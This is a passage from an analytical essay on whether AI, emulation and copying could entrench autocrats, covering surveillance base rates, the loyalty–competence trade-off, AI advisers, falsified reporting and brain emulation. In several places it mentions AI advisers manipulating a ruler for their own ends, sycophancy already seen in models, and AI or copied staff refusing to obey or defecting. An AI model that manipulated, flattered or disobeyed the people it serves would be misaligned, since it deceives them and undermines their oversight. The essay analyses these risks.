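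Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at confirming a suspect's identity, but they regard picking out future troublemakers from millions of ordinary citizens as a different kind of problem. Two workers might send equally angry messages this winter, and only one might organise a strike in the spring. If nothing in the data distinguishes them yet, more computing power won't reveal which one will. Their objection is therefore sound for people who have not yet decided whether to act, but much weaker for people who are already plotting and have left traces.

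It is also weaker when discontent is common. Suppose that 2,000 of the 10,000 people in a district oppose the government. The same 99 percent accurate system would flag 1,980 of them and 80 loyal citizens, for a total of 2,060. Provided that people had not learned to hide their views, this estimate would be close to the true number and could help a ruler decide where to send food or troops.

Surveillance is therefore only as useful as the analytic labour behind it, because more cameras produce more flags and somebody has to work out which ones matter. If human analysts spent two days on each of the 10,000 flagged people, the work would occupy about 90 of them for a year. An AI agent that cost $4 a file, the top of the range in the de-anonymisation study, would do it for $40,000. Only the most doubtful cases would then need an interview or a search. The surveillance view thus depends heavily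 on the replacement view. A ruler with good AI analysts could exploit data he already has. But the analysts would have to judge people who are hiding something, and current AI looks much less reliable at that than at rule-bound paperwork. The ruler would also still have to choose the threshold, and so decide how many innocent people to punish for each real threat.

### How people adapt

People change their behaviour once they know what a system looks for. Anastasopoulos and Lian compare this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the police search for certain words, people invent new ones. They leave their phones at home or move from public posts to private chats. Protesters in Hong Kong used umbrellas, masks and laser pointers against cameras, and in 2022 Chinese protesters held up blank sheets of paper, which had no forbidden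 words to detect. As people adapt, a system trained on their past behaviour becomes steadily worse at finding opponents.

Language models may shorten the time that each new trick for evading censorship works, because a model can often infer what an unfamiliar phrase means from the sentences around it, which a list of banned words cannot do. Evasion also makes recruiting harder, since an organiser who avoids phones and public posts is harder for potential supporters to find, as well as for the state. If surveillance limits every opposition group to people who already know and trust each other, it may protect the ruler without identifying anyone.

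Evading surveillance can itself leave traces. If a phone stays at home every Saturday afternoon while its owner goes out, an analyst might suspect secret meetings. But many people leave their phones at home when they play football or visit family, so treating this as suspicious would bring back the false alarms.

### Obedience from the belief in being watched

A state can also gain obedience without watching people, if they believe it might be. The standard image is the panopticon, a circular prison proposed by the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, in which one guard can see into any cell at any time. Prisoners cannot tell when the guard is looking, so they have to behave as if he always is. Jedlitschka describes East German rule in similar terms and considers the myth of an all-seeing Stasi crucial to its power. Schneier and Penney expect AI to strengthen such chilling effects, in which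 people censor themselves and conform because someone may be watching. They quote Larry Ellison, co-founder of the technology company Oracle, who predicted that citizens would be "on their best behavior" under constant recording.

The base-rate problem weakens detection much more than deterrence. In the example of the million people, only one flag in a thousand is correct, so almost everyone the police investigated would be innocent. But a citizen deciding whether to join the opposition has a 99 percent chance of being flagged if she joins and a 1 percent chance if she stays loyal. The same system can therefore make dissent 99 times as risky as obedience.

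That holds only if the police act on the flags. Suppose they can pursue only 100 of the roughly 10,000 flagged people and choose them at random. The dissident's risk falls to about 1 percent, and the loyal citizen's to one in 10,000. Dissent is still 99 times as risky, but a 1 percent chance of arrest may not frighten people with a serious grievance. But if people believe the police pursue every flag, they will behave as though the risk were still 99 percent.

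Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the panopticon bluff and think it is fragile. Once people see opponents go unpunished, or see the system flag someone who is obviously harmless, they may stop believing in it, and their fear may turn to anger. Better AI analysts would reduce the ruler's need to bluff, because the police could act against more of the actual opponents.

While the bluff works, it also makes the ruler's information less reliable. Frightened people write loyal messages and avoid dangerous subjects, even with friends. A ruler who used a model to analyse every one of those messages could conclude that the country was content, but the more the state had frightened people, the less the ruler could rely on that conclusion.

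## The view that a ruler's judgement is the limit

A ruler can have good information and an obedient staff and still ruin himself with one bad decision. In 1982 General Leopoldo Galtieri, who led Argentina's military junta, invaded the British-held Falkland Islands. Britain defeated his forces, he lost his post, and the junta fell soon afterwards. His soldiers had obeyed him, and even if he had watched every Argentine, he would not have learned that Britain would fight.

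Egorov and Sonin (2023) collect many decisions of this kind in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine*. Tsar Nicholas II entered the First World War although nobody was threatening Russia's core interests, and he lost his throne and his life as a result. Hitler attacked the Soviet Union before he had beaten Britain, then declared war on the United States. Most such rulers had councils, experts and professional staffs, but nobody who could overrule them. On the judgement view, obedient AI staff would not have saved these men and might have hastened their fall by carrying out bad orders faster.

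However, Egorov and Sonin deliberately picked cases that went wrong, so their list cannot show how often bad judgement removes a ruler. Some rulers on the list also kept power despite their mistakes. Mao's Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China quickly, caused a mass famine, and he nearly lost his supremacy as a result, but he ruled until he died. Saddam Hussein stayed in power for twelve years after losing the war over Kuwait.

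### What happens to growth when a ruler dies

Measuring how much individual rulers matter requires changes of ruler that are unrelated to how the country was doing. Most changes don't qualify, because a slump can bring a leader down. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter*, therefore used rulers' deaths from illness and accidents, which come at more or less random times.

The study covered 1,108 national leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, of whom 105 died in office. It excluded 28 assassinations, since trouble in the country might have prompted them. It also dropped cases with too little data or with two deaths close together, which left 57 deaths. For each one, it compared average growth in income per person in the five years before the death with that in the five years after, leaving out the year of the death.

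Even if leaders made no difference, the two averages would differ by chance. If σ is the standard deviation of a country's yearly growth and T is the number of years in each period, the chance difference has a variance of 2σ²/T. Jones and Olken divided the square of each actual change by this amount and averaged the results to get a number, J, which should be close to 1 if leaders do not matter. It was 1.31 for all 57 deaths and 1.62 for the autocrats among them. The size of the leader's effect follows from

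θ = σ√((J − 1)/T),

where θ is the change in yearly growth from a leader one standard deviation better than average, assuming that a leader's quality is unrelated to his predecessor's. With σ at 6 percentage points and T at five years, θ is about 1.5 points for all leaders and 2.1 for autocrats. Over twenty years, an extra 2.1 points a year would make an economy about 50 percent larger. In democracies they could detect no effect.

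Economic growth rose after some rulers died and fell after others did, so the average change was close to zero. China grew by 1.7 percent a year under Mao and by 5.9 percent afterwards. Mozambique's economy shrank by 7.7 percent a year under Samora Machel, who had nationalised all private land, and grew by 2.4 percent a year after he died. Among autocracies, a ruler's death affected growth most in those without political parties or a legislature, which fits the idea that a ruler's judgement matters most where nobody can correct it.

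But Jones and Olken measured growth, and we can learn little from their method about how leaders hold power. Their sample includes only leaders who died in office, so it excludes anyone removed because of a slump. Their concept of leader quality also mixes skill with aims. Machel nationalised land because he was a communist, and a more skilled communist might have done the same.

### Whether anyone can tell a good ruler from a lucky one

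Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, tried to estimate each individual leader's contribution to economic growth. They could distinguish the effect from zero for only about 45 of 650 leaders who had served at least three years. Luck moves growth so much from year to year that one can learn almost nothing about a leader from his average growth rate. In their simulations, judging leaders by that average produced larger errors than assuming all leaders were equally good.

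Easterly and Pennings have been less certain about autocracies. In an early draft, they found that leaders' effects could vary as much in democracies as in autocracies. In 2020 they found more variation among autocrats, but growth in autocracies was also noisier, so individual autocrats did not stand out more often than democratic leaders. In the published journal version, *Leader value added* (2025), they write that autocrats are "not much more likely" to stand out.

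Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck*, tested whether leaders affect economic growth by shuffling the order of each country's leaders while keeping the length of each one's time in office. If leaders matter, growth should fit the real order better than the shuffled ones. Suppose a country grew by 5, 5 and 1 percent in successive years, with one leader in office for the first two years and another for the third. The real order fits these figures perfectly. Reversing it would give one leader a year of 5 percent and the other a year of 5 and a year of 1, which fits badly. Using data from around the world, Berry and Fowler found strong evidence that leaders affect growth, more so in autocracies.

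Rizio and Skali (2020) found little evidence that autocrats are good for growth. In data from 1858 to 2010, autocrats whose countries grew faster than average appeared only about as often as chance would predict.

It is therefore fairly safe to say that who rules affects the economy, probably more so in an autocracy, but it is much harder to tell which rulers manage it well. Rulers have the same difficulty judging themselves. An autocrat may credit his own judgement for a boom that was mostly luck, and then trust that judgement when he is considering a war.

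### Why rulers choose mediocre advisers

Good advisers could make up for a ruler's poor judgement, but he may be afraid to appoint them because able subordinates are also more dangerous to him. Political scientists and economists call this the loyalty–competence trade-off. Egorov and Sonin modelled it in their 2011 paper on dictators and viziers, and used much the same relationship between ruler and adviser in their 2023 model.

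The ruler in the model does not know whether he is in danger. An expensive measure, such as doubling the palace guard, will save him if he is, but wastes money if he is not. He appoints an adviser to tell him. Any adviser notices a real danger, but a less able one also sees danger where there is none.

Suppose the ruler faces 100 uncertain situations and is in danger in 20 of them. An expert adviser sees danger in exactly those 20. A mediocre adviser who misreads half of the safe situations sees danger in 60, and 40 of those are false alarms.

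Now suppose a rival offers the adviser a reward if the ruler falls. An adviser who sees danger can report it and keep his wage, or tell the ruler that all is well. If the danger is real, the ruler does nothing and falls, and the adviser collects the reward. If it is a false alarm, the ruler survives, finds out about the lie and punishes him. The expert knows that the danger is real, so his betrayal is certain to work, while the mediocre adviser's would work only one time in three.

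If p is the chance that the danger is real, R the reward, w the wage and π the cost of the punishment, an adviser who sees danger gains from betrayal when

pR − (1 − p)π > w.

If the wage is 1 and the punishment is equivalent to losing 3, the expert will betray the ruler for any reward above 1, while the mediocre adviser would need more than 9. A ruler who appoints the mediocre adviser accepts 40 false alarms in exchange for loyalty.

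How much ability a ruler gives up in his advisers depends on what he would lose by falling from power. A ruler who expects a quiet retirement can risk appointing an expert, but one who has repressed his opponents has more to fear, because his successor may repress him to keep him from returning and doing it again. In the 2023 model this creates a vicious circle, in which repression makes a fall more frightening, so the ruler appoints less able advisers and makes worse decisions. Egorov and Sonin concede that some rulers do the opposite. Francisco Franco brought in technocrats in the late 1950s, two decades into his rule, and their reforms laid the foundation for Spain's economic boom.

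They also cite several empirical studies that confirm the trade-off, but their model is very simple. In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), one of them called the original version a "toy model", which gives a rough idea of how things work but is often no use for precise forecasts. In the 2023 version, a mediocre adviser wastes the ruler's money but never overlooks a threat. The model therefore explains a nervous, expensive regime better than it explains Galtieri, who overlooked the threat from the British navy.

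The same problem has different sources in other models. In *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, Zakharov (2016) makes loyalty depend on what a subordinate could expect if he stopped serving the dictator. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach has described a model in progress in which the dictator's right-hand man can attempt a coup and take his place.

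### An adviser who is both able and loyal

An AI adviser that no rival could bribe would remove the trade-off between ability and loyalty. The ruler would have no reason to settle for a mediocre adviser, and in the example he would get 20 warnings, all correct. The most frightened rulers would gain the most, because they have had to make do with the worst advisers. They would also lose a reason for restraint. In the model, a ruler who represses his opponents gets worse advice, but with an able and loyal AI adviser he could repress them and still be well advised.

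Even an imperfect AI system could help the ruler by checking on human advisers. Suppose it exposed half of the expert's lies in time for the ruler to save himself. The expert would then be rewarded half the time and punished the other half, so he would need a reward above 5, instead of 1, to betray the ruler. Because lying would be riskier, the ruler could appoint more capable people.

All this assumes that the AI system and the engineers who control it are loyal. An AI adviser might manipulate the ruler for its own ends, which raises the question of whether AI staff would obey.

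### A virtual Bismarck

Amodei lists strategic advice as one way AI could entrench autocracy. He imagines powerful AI advising a country, a group or an individual on geopolitical strategy as a "virtual Bismarck", after the Prussian statesman who unified Germany in 1871. It could improve a regime's diplomacy, military planning and economic policy, and make its drones, surveillance and propaganda more effective. It could probably also find methods that nobody has thought of. Amodei finds it hard to say what limits governments should set on such advice, because democracies have legitimate uses for it too.

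Some of the value of a virtual Bismarck would depend on who else had one. If Argentina and Britain had both had one in 1982, neither would have gained much advantage in the fighting. But to avoid disaster, Galtieri only needed someone to persuade him not to invade, and that advice would have been just as good if the British had been equally well advised.

How much a ruler's own competence matters with an AI adviser depends on how often the ruler follows its advice. Suppose a poor ruler gets 60 percent of important decisions right on his own, a gifted one gets 90 percent right, and the adviser is right 95 percent of the time. If both rulers always follow the adviser, both get 95 percent right. If each follows it in a random half of cases, they get about 78 and 93 percent right, and the gap between them shrinks from 30 percentage points to 15.

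The benefit is greatest when a single mistake can be fatal. If a regime needed ten right decisions in a row to survive, the poor ruler would have less than a 1 percent chance on his own and the gifted ruler a 35 percent chance. Either would have a 60 percent chance with the adviser.

However, rulers are most likely to reject advice on the questions they feel surest about, which may be where they most need it. If the poor ruler follows the adviser only when it agrees with him, he still gets only 60 percent of his decisions right. The real Bismarck served one king for more than a quarter of a century, but William II dismissed him within two years of taking the throne in 1888. A ruler with a brilliant adviser needs less knowledge and analytical skill, but he has to be willing to hear that he is wrong.

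A ruler also needs advisers who tell him the truth. Amodei mentions sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, among the faults that researchers have already seen in AI models. Courtiers flatter a ruler because they fear him. An AI system has no such reason to flatter him, but its engineers have reason to fear him, and they will probably build a pleasing adviser if he rewards them for it.

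A ruler with several AI advisers would have to decide which to believe when they disagreed. If one was right 95 percent of the time and another 90 percent, then over 20 major decisions the first would typically be right 19 times and the second 18, which is too small a difference to show which is more reliable. The ruler could test them more fairly than human advisers have been tested, by having them make thousands of small forecasts, such as how much grain a port will ship next week. But a system that forecasts grain shipments well might still be wrong about whether a foreign power will fight.

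Even with a perfect adviser, a ruler would choose his own aims. Stalin continued collectivisation despite his colleagues' warnings. An AI adviser could have shown him a safer way to stay in power, but he also wanted to end private farming. Good advice might therefore make a ruler's aims matter more, because rulers with destructive aims would come closer to achieving them.

AI advice could also make a gifted ruler easier to replace. Kotkin told Patel that the men around Stalin knew they could not do what he did. Removing him might have saved their lives, but they feared losing the revolution. With an AI adviser as capable as Bismarck, any of them might have felt able to do the job. A ruler who wanted to remain indispensable would have to keep the best adviser to himself.

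### Advice based on false reports

A brilliant adviser with false information will give bad advice, and officials in a dictatorship have strong reasons to supply false information. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, local officials suppress alerts and leave incidents out of their reports when the leadership demands stability, and exaggerate threats to look zealous when it demands vigilance. Companies that sell surveillance systems to the state also overstate how reliable they are. An AI system then turns this distorted information into precise-looking figures, which the ruler may trust more than he would have trusted the officials.

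The errors can grow as reports move upwards. Suppose a province harvests 100 tonnes of grain, and officials at each of four levels add 10 percent to the figure they receive. The capital will read that the harvest was 146 tonnes. If it orders the province to hand over 30 percent of that, it will take 44 tonnes and leave the farmers with 56 percent of their grain instead of the intended 70 percent. An AI system could plan the deliveries very efficiently, but if it used the reported figure, people would still go hungry.

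Automated reporting could remove some of these lies, because the figures would not come from officials with careers to protect. If an AI system estimated the harvest from satellite images to within 10 percent, it would report between 90 and 110 tonnes, far closer to the truth than the officials' 146. It would not need to check every district, because officials who knew that the capital checked one in ten at random would have a good reason to exaggerate less. Rulers have always been able to send inspectors, but local officials could bribe or frighten them.

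People still decide what a system records, however, and some can change the records. China's pandemic health codes were colours on a phone that determined whether someone could travel. Anastasopoulos and Lian recount that in 2022, when savers in Henan province tried to travel to a protest after a banking scandal, local officials reportedly turned their codes red to stop them. Anyone in Beijing who looked only at the codes would have seen a risk of infection instead of a protest. Automated reporting is most useful for things that leave physical traces, such as crops, traffic and electricity use, and much less useful for finding out whether officials are competent or citizens are loyal.

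A ruler's own decisions can corrupt the data too. Suppose an AI system wrongly rates a province as content. The ruler cuts spending there and orders the newspapers to praise the new policy. The next version of the system learns from those newspapers and rates the province as even happier. In a democracy, an opposition newspaper or a lost election would probably expose the mistake. If an authoritarian ruler allowed such criticism, he would help his opponents find each other. He might let a few trusted analysts see uncensored information, but they would then know things that could be used against him, and he would again have to worry about able subordinates.

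### Planning an economy

Economists have argued about a similar problem for decades. In the 1940s Friedrich Hayek, a critic of socialism, held that central planners could never gather the knowledge an economy depends on, because it is scattered among millions of people and constantly changing. A shopkeeper notices that her customers want thicker coats, and a foreman knows which machine is about to break. When people act on such knowledge, prices change, and others can respond to those prices without anyone reporting to a ministry.

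Soviet leaders came to hope that computers would rescue planning after earlier disappointments. In 1965 they had tried market incentives, which did not work. Three years later the Prague Spring, an attempt at political reform in communist Czechoslovakia, convinced them that reform could end the system. Kotkin told Patel that this left them with "technological fantasies".

Faster computers and far more data have revived the idea. In the 2018 Axios article *Artificial intelligence is giving tyrants a brand new advantage*, Andrew Ng, who founded the AI laboratory Google Brain, said that information could now flow to the centre very quickly, so central planning could begin to challenge the free market. Nicholas Wright, a neuroscientist who works on technology, was more doubtful in the same article. He thought it plausible that vast new systems of control would be cheap enough to run for autocracies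 to compete with democracies, but called this "still just a bet".

Ng's argument is strongest for information that already exists in digital form. An AI system could read every shop's sales each evening and notice the demand for thicker coats. It would have more trouble with information that people have a reason to hide. A factory manager who can make 120 machines a month will report a capacity of 100 if he expects the true figure to bring a higher target, whether he reports to a ministry or a computer. The system might catch him by comparing his factory's electricity use with that of similar factories. But some knowledge does not exist until people have to choose. A customer may not know how much she would give up for a better coat until she sees the price.

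But a ruler does not need to plan the economy to benefit from AI. Kotkin describes a dilemma in China, where too little economic freedom reduces employment and growth, while too much creates rich people with power of their own. If the leadership could use AI to identify early which entrepreneurs were becoming dangerous, it could restrain them and leave the rest of the market alone, which might help it hold power more than a perfect economic plan would.

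## The view that rulers could be enhanced or copied

Supporters of the enhancement view think that technology could eventually alter the ruler's own mind, which an AI adviser does not do. Their most ambitious idea is uploading, which researchers call whole-brain emulation. A ruler who existed as software might speed himself up by buying more computers, or put a copy of himself in every ministry.

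Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, describes how uploading might work. Technicians would freeze a brain, slice it, scan the slices at high resolution and use image-processing software to reconstruct the network of neurons. A computer would then run the reconstructed network. The procedure would destroy the original brain.

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish an emulation from a simulation. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the brain, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes. A language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation. It might imitate the writer's style and opinions well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably invent one. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. For a ruler, the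 difference would matter most in a crisis, because a model trained on his speeches might approve a budget as he would have but handle a mutiny differently.

Emulating a brain requires more than a map of its wiring. The map shows which neurons connect, but not how strong each connection is or how that strength changes with learning. Researchers therefore also have to record neurons at work in living brains and build a model that fits both kinds of data. If the model left out learning, the emulated ruler could not remember a morning meeting by the afternoon.

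Nobody knows how detailed the scan would have to be. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists, of whom 70.5 percent agreed that the brain stores long-term memories mainly in the pattern and strength of its connections. But the respondents reached no clear consensus on which physical features matter, or at what scale.

### Where the research stands

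The largest brain map so far, by number of neurons, is of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, report that it covers over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, about half a million times as many. The largest piece of human brain imaged in comparable detail is about a cubic millimetre, and people have fully checked only 104 of its neurons, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

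Recording neural activity lags further behind. No one has yet recorded at least 90 percent of any animal's neurons simultaneously at single-cell resolution. Even in the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, researchers have recorded only about half.

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked, cleaned its head, turned towards a smell and ate. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the company plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years. The fly's brain model dates from 2024, and *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, explains that much of it rests on assumption. The modellers used a map of the fly's brain that gave them only which neurons connect and at how many points. They gave every neuron the same firing threshold,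 because nobody can measure each one. Their tests on live flies confirmed some of the model's predictions and contradicted others. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) adds that they silenced most of the virtual brain during the feeding test, and that the model could not learn.

Simulations of larger brains rely even more on guesswork. According to Рамблер's *Ученые воспроизвели кору головного мозга на компьютере*, researchers ran a model of a mouse's cortex with nine or ten million neurons on a Japanese supercomputer in late 2025. One of them, Anton Arkhipov, noted that smaller models sometimes behave correctly for the wrong biological reasons, which would make them simulations in the sense above. In 2024 a team at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 GPUs, the chips that also run AI models. The team estimated the wiring from an MRI scan,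 which is far too coarse to show single cells. The simulation covered about five minutes of brain activity and ran at 1/120th of normal speed, at which a ruler would need 20 hours to make a ten-minute decision.

Schons estimates that the first emulation of a human brain could arrive in the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars, if researchers first succeed with a much smaller brain. He calls this optimistic and says it could easily take 20 to 50 years longer and cost ten times as much. Even if the early date is right, a ruler who is 70 today would be over 90 by then. Schons also expects the first emulations to combine data from many brains, so they would not reproduce any particular person. A ruler would have little use for a generic mind without his memories or aims.

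More money could bring these dates forward. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Stanford researchers plan to spend five years collecting data for a "digital twin" of the human brain. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) notes doubts about whether such a twin is feasible or useful.

### A cleverer ruler

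A ruler could in principle become more intelligent without uploading. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a summary of part of a book by Bostrom, lists biological enhancement and brain–computer interfaces as separate routes to greater intelligence. But uploading would make experiments easier, because software is easier to alter than a living brain.

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, suggests that researchers could change an emulation's software to mimic the effects of drugs, surgery or different genes. He expects most such changes to leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill, so researchers would try them on many copies, keep the few that improved and delete the rest. If one change in a thousand helped, a ruler who used this method would have to create and delete about 999 damaged copies of himself for each cleverer one.

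The ruler would then have to decide whether to hand over power to the improved copy. It might have lost some of his aims along with his limitations, and it would be better at hiding this than he would be at detecting it. He would face the same trade-off between loyalty and competence with his copy as with an able subordinate.

A ruler who solved this problem could be formidable. The blog post *3. Uploading* imagines someone with Stalin's morals who uploads himself and reaches an IQ of 10,000 while everyone else is far behind. That score has no real meaning, since IQ tests rank people against each other, but the post's argument doesn't depend on the number. The argument is that uploaded people would be no more trustworthy than other people, and that whoever improved himself fastest could dominate the rest, perhaps through superhuman persuasion. Persuasion that powerful would weaken the objection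 that a clever ruler still depends on his soldiers, because he could talk them out of a mutiny. But there is no evidence yet that any mind could reliably do this to thousands of frightened soldiers, and the tsar's soldiers in Petrograd had seen hunger in the streets for themselves.

The race would also begin before anyone was superhuman. If generals and ministers expected a ruler to become impossible to remove next year, they would have a strong reason to remove him now or to demand the same enhancement for themselves.

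### A faster ruler

A faster ruler would have more time to think but no better judgement. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Hanson describes a future economy of emulated people, or ems, some running up to a thousand times as fast as humans. He expects an em's hardware to cost roughly in proportion to its speed, so an hour of thought, as the em experiences it, would cost about the same at any speed.

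The East German informants from the first example could have filed some two million reports a year. At ten minutes each, reading them all would take about 333,000 hours. An emulation of the ruler running day and night at 38 times human speed could finish in a year. It would presumably still get tired, but Shulman points out that one could save an emulation while it was fresh and restore that state whenever it tired. Before each reset, the emulated ruler would have to write down what he had read, or he would forget it.

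Speed helps much less when the ruler depends on slower people. To a ruler thinking at a thousand times human speed, one minute of an official's speech would feel like 17 hours, and a day's wait for troops to reach a province would feel like nearly three years. He could slow down or pause himself, but then he would lose the extra thinking time.

Running fast would also give him more time to change his mind. After one calendar year at that speed, he would have lived a thousand years and might no longer share the goals his supporters had backed him for. A ruler who sped himself up only in emergencies would avoid most of this risk.

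### Copies who share the ruler's aims

A ruler would have far less need to watch his officials, or to worry about them in a crisis, if they were copies of himself with the same aims. Making him more intelligent or faster could not give him such a staff.

Patel's *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025) applies the idea to a company. He imagines an AI version of Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, replacing all 30,000 of its middle managers. Copies of this "AI Sundar" would plan every product, review every piece of code and handle every negotiation, so that the whole company followed one vision. A central "mega-Sundar" would absorb everything the copies learned. Patel thinks this would eliminate the firm's principal-agent problem, where employees pursue different aims from their employer's. He specifies that the essay is about advanced AI, not emulations of existing people,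 and he was only 25 percent confident that it roughly described how such firms would work.

If a ruler could be copied, about 115 copies running without pause could spend an hour a year alone with each of a million officials, since a year has 8,760 hours. A human ruler who did nothing else for twelve hours a day would need 228 years to meet them all. With copies, every official would know that the ruler himself would be asking the questions, and no superior could filter the answers.

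The copies would have to tell each other what they had learned. If each of the 115 gave the original a ten-minute report every day, he would spend 19 hours a day listening. Adding a layer of ten copies to combine the reports would cut this to 100 minutes, but he would lose detail, as rulers do with human staff. Unlike human staff, the copies would have no reason to flatter him or hide bad news, as long as they shared his aims.

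The copies would also be expensive. Schons estimates that running even a simple model of a human brain would take about 20,000 GPUs. At $2 an hour for each chip, the price in the earlier camera example, 115 copies would use 2.3 million chips and cost about $40 billion a year. Human interviewers at $50 an hour would cost $50 million for the same million hours, so the ruler would be paying about 800 times as much for interviewers he could trust.

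Shulman argues that emulations would tend to form "superorganisms", groups of related copies in which each member would sacrifice itself for the group's aims. Billions of copies of one saved mind could staff an "ideologically uniform military, bureaucracy, and police force", perhaps with one copy watching each resident. He thinks they could enforce a liberal constitution or prevent the spread of terrible weapons, but could also create a permanent totalitarian regime.

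With emulation, a ruler could copy a subordinate instead of himself. Suppose only one officer in 10,000 is highly able and completely loyal. The ruler could not recruit enough of them to fill a police force, but he would need to find only one, whom he could copy as often as he liked.

Finding the right officer would also be easier than it was for Stalin. He could send a provocateur to the same man only so many times before the man became suspicious. As Shulman explains, a ruler could put copies through staged situations and inspect their software directly. Each test could start from the same saved state, so no copy would remember earlier tests. An officer who would join one staged plot in a hundred has less than a one in 20,000 chance of refusing a thousand in a row. The ruler would still learn little about how the officer would act in situations that nobody had thought to stage.

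### Copies who want the same throne

The simplest objection to copying a ruler is that the copies might compete for power. If a ruler mainly wants his party to govern, his copies will want the same and will not care which of them gives the orders. But if he mainly wants to rule personally, each copy will want to be the one who rules. Each would also remember having ruled the country and might see no reason to give way to another. People who fight their way to the top of a dictatorship probably care a good deal about ruling personally, which makes them poorer candidates for copying than an officer who genuinely wants to serve.

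Shulman replies that a soldier willing to die for her country might accept deletion many times over if other copies carried on her work. He adds that some people would not regard deletion as death if a nearly identical copy survived. He cites a 2009 survey of philosophers in which more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere, while slightly fewer thought that the person dies. He also argues that even a selfish person might want his future copies to cooperate, because if he cared equally about the two people he was about to become, he would want each to care about the other as much as himself. Such a person could train himself to think that way before the scan, though he might not keep to it afterwards.

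Copies that began with the same loyalties would have different experiences, and one that spent a year in a hungry province might come to sympathise with the people there. Shulman proposes deleting each copy after a short period of work and replacing it with a new one made from the original saved version. That would limit changes in loyalty, but a copy working as a police officer would forget his informants and unfinished cases if he were reset every week. He could leave notes for his replacement, but the notes might also pass on his doubts. Shulman suggests saving a new version once a copy has learned a job, but the ruler would then have to test that version's loyalty as well.

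In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replied to Shulman that people and organisations have been much better at sharing values in small groups than in large ones, and that detecting and removing differences in values could take a lot of resources. Emulations that adapted to different jobs might be impossible to merge again, so Patel's central mind might be unable to absorb them. A single copy that was best on average might be much worse at each job than a specialist. Hanson added that even people with identical values can coordinate badly. If two copies of a ruler each saw unrest in their own province, both might honestly conclude that the only reserve division should come to them.

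Hanson argued mainly against the claim that superorganisms would take over whole civilisations, and his reply is weaker against the idea of a ruler who needs only a few thousand reliable officers. He thinks ordinary contracts and property rights could achieve most of the same cooperation more cheaply, but somebody has to enforce the contracts, and a dictator cannot trust the enforcers. Hanson also accepted that workers copied from one trained em would find it somewhat easier to agree on values.

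Identical copies could all defect together. In Granovetter's model of mutiny, identical copies in identical circumstances would have the same threshold for defecting. If each would defect after seeing one other defect, the force would stay loyal until a single copy defected, perhaps because it was ordered to shoot at its home town, and then all the others would follow. A rival who found an argument that persuaded one copy could also use it on the rest.

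Copies would share the ruler's errors too. If General Galtieri had consulted 115 copies of himself in 1982, they could have read far more about the British navy, but they might all have drawn the same wrong conclusions. Patel says that a company's internal planning needs the outside check of profits and losses. A ruler who surrounded himself with copies would remove some of the few people likely to disagree with him, and his first outside check might be losing a war.

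### Whoever runs the computers

An uploaded ruler would depend completely on whoever controlled his hardware. The people running it could pause him, alter him, or start a copy from last year's backup and declare it the real ruler. A few technicians might be enough to remove him, whereas the tsar fell in 1917 only after thousands of soldiers refused to shoot.

Someone might also steal a copy of the ruler. According to the chapter summaries on Hanson's website for *The Age of Em*, most ems would fear mind-theft because it could lead to torture, slavery and the exposure of their secrets. Schons puts the memory needed for a human simulation at one to three petabytes, which would fit on about a hundred hard disks of 30 terabytes each. Conspirators could study a stolen copy with the same tests that would let the ruler check his officers. They could question it about his informants and rehearse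 their coup against it a thousand times, erasing its memory after each attempt.

The website also says that ems would have many ways to avoid mind-theft, and a ruler could make such theft difficult. He could keep copies in several data centres, so that no single team could switch him off, and have trusted copies watch the engineers. But each extra copy would be another that someone could steal. People or robots would still have to repair the machines and supply the electricity, and he could not be sure of replacing the people until he had robots he trusted.

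A ruler who tried to copy himself would be in the most danger when his brain was scanned. The known methods require a dead brain, so he would have to die and trust his engineers to start the copy, just when his subordinates could gain most by not starting it. They could even run an altered copy that approved whatever they wanted. Outsiders might struggle to tell the difference, since it would have his voice and most of his memories.

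### Obedient AI without a scan

Obedient AI could provide most of the benefits of enhancing or copying rulers, and sooner. The AI systems of 2026 can already finish some tasks that take a person about a week, while the most complete brain maps are of flies. An AI official would not need 20,000 GPUs to simulate every neuron in a human brain, because most of the brain is irrelevant to a task such as auditing tax returns. The AI Sundar in Patel's company could be any sufficiently capable AI system with the right aims, so the advantages of copying do not require emulation.

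A ruler might still prefer an emulated person to an AI system, mainly because giving the AI the right aims could be difficult. He might specify them badly, or the AI might not obey. A faithful emulation of a loyal officer would already have the officer's loyalties. If engineers could not make AI obedient, copying people might be the only way to produce a loyal staff.

But a small scanning error might change the emulation's character and make it disloyal, so the ruler would need to test it in much the same way as he would test an AI system. For undemanding work, he might instead use a language model trained on all his orders and letters, which could handle an ordinary meeting with an official roughly as he would, without a brain scan. It would be least reliable in a crisis, when he would probably take over anyway. Uploading therefore seems worthwhile for a ruler mainly if brain scanning succeeds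 while AI stays disobedient for decades, or if he hopes to outlive his body.

Patel expects the principal-agent problem to return in a worse form between the copies staffing a company, who would know everything about it, and the shareholders, who would know almost nothing. A human ruler with a staff of copied AI systems would be in the shareholders' position. If he uploaded himself and filled the government with his own copies, the party leaders who had put him in power would be in that position.

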